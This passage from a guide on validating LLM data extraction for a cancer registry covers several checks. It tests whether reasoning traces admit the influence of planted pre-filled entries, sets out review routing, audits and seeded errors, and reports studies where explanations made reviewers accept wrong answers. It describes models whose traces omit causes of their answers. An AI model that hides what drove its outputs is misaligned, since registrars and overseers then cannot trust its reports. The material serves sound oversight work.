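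6. Calculate the share of notes that receive the planted value with the cued prompt (s₁) and with the control prompt (s₀).
7. Have two people read every trace that led to the planted value, with traces from the control runs mixed in. They should record whether the trace credits the entry, mentions it without relying on it, or leaves it out. They should do the same for the visible rationale.

The effect of the entry is s₁ − s₀. The control prompt is necessary because the model will sometimes switch to the planted value by chance, and those traces have nothing to acknowledge. If m is the share of traces with the planted value that credit the entry, the corrected acknowledgement rate is:

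a = m × s₁ / (s₁ − s₀)

Suppose the model gives the planted value for 20% of notes with the cue and 2% without it. When it gives that value with the cue, 45% of the traces credit the entry. The corrected rate is 0.45 × 0.20 / 0.18, or 50%. This may be slightly too high because the formula assumes that traces never credit the entry when the model switches by chance.

The number of notes depends on how often the entry works. To estimate the uncorrected rate m to within 10 percentage points at the 95% level, the registry needs about 96 traces with the planted value:

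| Notes that receive the planted value | Notes needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 240 |
| 20% | 480 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 5% | 1,920 |

A pilot with 50 notes will give a rough estimate of the first column. If none of the 50 receives the planted value, the true share could still be as high as 6%, but it may not be worth running 2,000 notes to find out what the traces disclose about such a weak influence.

Running a version with the correct value is also useful, since most existing entries will be correct. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, Claude's explanations mentioned about half of the wrong hints and none of the correct ones, so a model that reliably discloses wrong entries may not disclose correct ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that customers who get only a summary of the reasoning can monitor little of it. For them, the test measures only what the summary mentions.

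If the entry has a clear effect, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the prompt. The model then fills in the field from the note alone. A program compares the result with the existing entry and sends any disagreement to a person. This works whether or not the traces accurately report the entry's influence. Where the model has to see earlier entries, perhaps to update a patient's history, the registry can use the acknowledgement rate to judge how far to rely on traces to find copied values.

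An institution that runs an open-weight model can add a mediation analysis. It combines each prompt with each trace, after cutting the sentence that states the value, and records the probability of the planted "no". The averages might look like this:

| | Trace written without the entry | Trace written with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the entry | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the entry | 0.30 | 0.90 |

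The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Most of the entry's influence passes through the trace, so the trace probably contains an argument for "no" that a reviewer could check against the note, such as a remark that nobody has biopsied the lesions. If the indirect effect had been near zero, correcting the argument in the trace would not have changed the value.

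Barez and colleagues warn that a model that mentions a planted cue may still leave out other causes, so a good result with pre-filled entries applies only to those entries. The registry should repeat the test with cues that occur in its own documents, starting with family history. It can take notes with weak evidence of metastases, add "Father had metastatic prostate cancer" to one copy and "Father had osteoarthritis" to another, and compare how often the model answers "yes". If the father's cancer makes "yes" more common while the traces cite only the patient's scan, the traces omit a cause that a registrar would need to know about.

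## Sending extractions and rationales to human reviewers

Even after testing its pipeline, a registry must decide for each new document whether a person should read the case or the value should be released, meaning entered in the database without that reading. Chen and colleagues outline a sequence of extraction, validation, review and release. They send a case to a person when a check fails, the model abstains or confidence is low, the document is unlike the ones the pipeline was built for, or monitoring raises an alarm. A missing, invalid or unsupported quotation can also trigger review.

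### The review load for 10,000 documents

Take a strict rule that releases a value only if its quotation appears word for word in the document and a judge model accepts the quotation as support. The rates that Windisch and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, give these results for 10,000 documents:

| Result | Documents | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "unclear" | 1,570 | review |
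| The quotation fails the string search | 100 | review |
| The judge rejects the quotation | about 2,170 | review |
| The judge accepts the quotation | about 6,160 | release |

The calculation assumes the judge accepts 74.0% of valid quotes, its acceptance rate for all values with a quotation. Reviewers would have to read about 3,840 documents, which would take 320 hours at five minutes each.

The reviewers' workload depends heavily on which model extracts the values and which one judges them. With Gemini 3 Flash extracting and GPT-5.2 judging, the rule releases only about 4,380 values and sends more than 5,600 to reviewers.

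Most of the values the judge rejects would be correct. GPT-5.2 gave a correct label with a valid quote in 77.0% of runs, so about 630 of the 8,330 values with valid quotes are wrong. Even if the judge rejected all of those, about 1,540 of the 2,170 rejected values would be correct. A reviewer who keeps confirming correct values may start to approve values without reading them.

The judge will also accept some wrong values. The macro-F1 for the accepted group was 0.947, which suggests that perhaps one released value in twenty is wrong, or about 300 in all. This is only a rough estimate because macro-F1 isn't an error rate.

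The rule also needs changing for fields that most notes never mention, because it would send every "not documented" to a person, and those could make up most of the database. A registry could instead release empty values when a keyword search finds no mention of the field, and audit them separately. That audit should be large, because *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models extracting data for meta-analyses were precise but consistently left out key information.

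### Auditing what the rule releases

Since nobody reads the released values, the registry has to audit a random sample of them. If a sample of n values contains no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate, p, comes from the same formula as for repeated runs that all agree:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three is an approximation that works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 sampled values contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 60 wrong values among the 6,160 released. One error in the sample raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. If 5% of the released values are wrong, the sample will contain about 15 errors, and the registry should tighten its rule for releasing values.

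The limit applies only to the group the registry sampled. A sample of 300 spread over 50 fields has six values per field, which is too few to learn much about any one field, so each important field needs its own sample. Auditors should read the whole note before they see the released value.

A small manual audit can reveal a problem that automatic checks miss. *Interaction-finder* describes a system that searches biomedical articles for associations, such as those between genes and diseases. A program located 98% of the system's roughly 200,000 quotations in the source text. The researchers also checked one extraction from each of 60 topics by hand, and the passage supported the association in 54. The six failures show that unsupported entries are fairly common, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

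### Which fields need a person

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that three open-weight models and a clinical research assistant made on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The models ran on a local computer, and the assistant worked manually. Each filled in 185 fields per report. Expert sonographers supplied the reference answers.

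The research assistant got 98.4% of the fields right, and the best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0%. The assistant made about three errors per report and the model made 26. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medical content. A typical mistake was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but enter it in one field instead of three. The model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but worse on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation or match a term to the right code.

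The figures by field type don't fit the overall score of 86%. Weighted by the number of fields of each type, they average about 78%, so the exact gaps between field types are doubtful. But *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* reports a similar pattern in a systematic review, with high agreement on structured variables and less on interpretive ones.

Li and colleagues recommend that software check dates and numbers and send a person only those that fail, and that a person verify every field that needs clinical interpretation. The software should also check what reviewers enter, since a rule could have caught the measurements that the research assistant didn't split.

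Some reports need a full reading, regardless of which fields they contain. On a few with unusual formatting or many negated and conditional findings, the best model's accuracy fell below 65%, which means more than 60 wrong fields in each. A reviewer used to finding only a few per report could easily miss most of the errors. A prompt that named the seven most important fields made little difference, so the registry can't rely on prompt instructions to fix this.

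### Do rationales help reviewers catch errors?

Explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants hard factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional model. Each participant saw correct and incorrect answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with incorrect ones, though the links in this experiment were real and mostly relevant.

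Highlighting, like explanations, can make people miss more wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) tests a prompt that makes a model mark the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In its experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths and reading questions, either with the highlights or without. Those who saw highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for those who didn't. They recognised more of the correct answers (84.5% against 78.8%) but far fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% against 72.2%).

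In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims using a model's verdict and two evidence documents that they could open on the same screen. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or neither, and could use the verdict or ask for more research. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used wrong verdicts. However, participants opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

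| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Wrong answers accepted without it | Wrong answers accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | sources | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | explanation and sources | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| *HoT* | highlights | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| *Show me the evidence* | explanation of the verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% |
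| *Show me the evidence* | explanation of the uncertainty | 35.5% | 32.1% |

The acceptance rates are so high in the first experiment partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

Average accuracy can improve even when highlights cause reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 values are wrong and reviewers behave like the students. With highlights, they would miss about 23 of the wrong values instead of 14, but they would also wrongly reject about 147 correct values instead of 201. A wrong value in a registry usually does more harm than a needless second look at a correct one.

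The layout of a rationale also affects how accurately people check it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 participants check written solutions to school maths problems and find any faulty step. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive layouts, the best of which drew the steps as a graph. Participants were also slightly faster with the interactive layouts. But 450 of the 500 solutions contained errors, and reviewers who expect nearly every case to be right may be less alert than these participants were.

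User ratings are weaker evidence. Participants in a test of *HANSEL* (2026), an interface that shows highlighted evidence for a web agent's answers, rated answers much easier to verify with it than with the alternative. The students in the highlighting experiment worked faster but missed more errors.

The evidence closest to registry work is a randomised trial in which staff reviewed the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer to check whether they might qualify for clinical trials. Staff were 76.5% accurate with a language model and 71.1% accurate alone, and a chart took about 37 minutes either way. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, two or three clinicians set the reference answers without knowing which group a chart belonged to. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the model helped most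 with tumour biomarkers and staging.

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that where the model was right but staff were sceptical, staff working with the model did worse than the model alone. In other areas, staff accepted the model's mistakes. The trial tested the model's help as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the suggested value.

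### Rationale first or an independent reading first

Reviewers can start from the pipeline's value and rationale, or they can read the note first, as experts do when they annotate a test set.

None of the experiments above compared these two orders, but the pilot sessions for *Show me the evidence* suggest that the task affects what reviewers pay attention to. The first three people had to decide whether a claim was true, with no time limit, and they often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers wanted to study reliance on the model, so they changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes. In the next two sessions, participants shifted their attention to the model's output. Five people are very few, but a registry that wants its reviewers to read notes should ask them to find the value themselves rather than approve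 the model's.

An independent reading could work like this:

1. The screen shows the note and the field's coding rules, but not the pipeline's output.
2. The reviewer enters a value and marks the evidence.
3. The screen reveals the pipeline's value, with its quotation highlighted in the full note.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the first answer, and the audit record stores both.
5. If the two values still differ, a second reviewer decides without knowing which came from the model.

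The last step guards against reviewers sticking to a wrong first answer. The systematic review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* used a similar order. Two people independently finished extracting the data before they consulted Claude's version.

Reading the note before seeing the model's draft takes more time than approving the draft, at least when the reviewer would otherwise skip the note. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, people who corrected a model's draft did better than people who worked manually, but there were only two participants. The cancer trial found no time savings. A reasonable compromise is to require an independent reading for interpretive fields and for the audit sample. For dates and measurements, reviewers can start from the quotation, as long as they see it in the full note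 and without a persuasive explanation beside it.

### When review becomes a formality

Reviewers may approve values without checking them. The most useful warning signs are the review time per document and the share of outputs that clinicians accept, both of which Chen and colleagues recommend tracking. A run of ten-second approvals of five-page notes is strong evidence that reviewers aren't checking, because nobody can read five pages that quickly. A gradual fall in review time is harder to interpret, because reviewers also get faster with practice. Recorded times can also be unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had reviewers verify Claude's extractions and found it difficult to track time on task consistently.

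The software should also record whether the reviewer opened the source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Clicking may not have caused the difference, because more careful people may have clicked more.

A 99% acceptance rate is fine if 99% of the values are right, so the registry needs to compare the acceptance rate with the error rate from a blind audit of the same queue. If the audit finds that 10% of the values are wrong but reviewers correct only 2% of all values, they are missing most of the errors.

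Seeded errors measure this directly. The registry puts cases with known wrong values into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. It should include several kinds:

- a wrong value with a quotation about somebody else, such as the father
- a wrong value with a convincing quotation that another line of the note contradicts
- "not documented" for a note that does report metastases.

The test should also include correct cases with known answers, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Reviewers should know that the registry seeds errors, but not which cases contain them or when they appear. Seeded cases have to be rare enough to keep the queue realistic. *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) describes a test with deliberately wrong highlights on 10 of 20 samples. That rate suits a short experiment, but registry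 staff would soon learn to ignore the highlights. The software must remove every seeded value before release.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 85%. If they also corrected 300 real errors, the queue probably contained 300 / 0.75 = 400 real errors, so about 100 got through. This estimate assumes that seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones, so the seeded errors need plausible rationales.

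The detection rate also affects the audit sample. If the auditors miss a quarter of errors, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3 / (300 × 0.75), or 1.3%, instead of 1%.

### When to validate again

The results of a validation apply to one combination of model, prompt, documents and reviewers. Windisch and colleagues warn that their own figures belong to particular model snapshots and default settings, and that vendor updates could change them. The registry should decide in advance which changes require new tests:

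| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model snapshot or provider | All the tests on expert-labelled notes, including stability and faithfulness |
| New prompt, schema or coding rules | A comparison of the old and new versions on the affected fields |
| New judge model or judge prompt | The comparison with experts' verdicts, and the estimate of the review load |
| New hospital, note template or document type | Expert annotation of a sample from the new source |
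| Sudden change in coverage, support or the share of "yes" values | A run on a fixed set of notes, to find out whether the pipeline or the patients changed |
| New reviewers or a new review screen | The seeded errors |

The judge determines which values skip human review, so switching to a more lenient one can let more errors into the database even if the extractions stay the same. This change is easy to overlook because the extraction model hasn't changed.

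Chen and colleagues would release a new version only after it passes tests on a retained set of cases and a canary period, in which it handles a small part of the live work. They also want the institution to be able to return to the previous version. During the canary period, the registry should audit more of the released values than usual. If the new version fails, reviewers can use the version numbers in the audit record to find every value it has already released and start with those.
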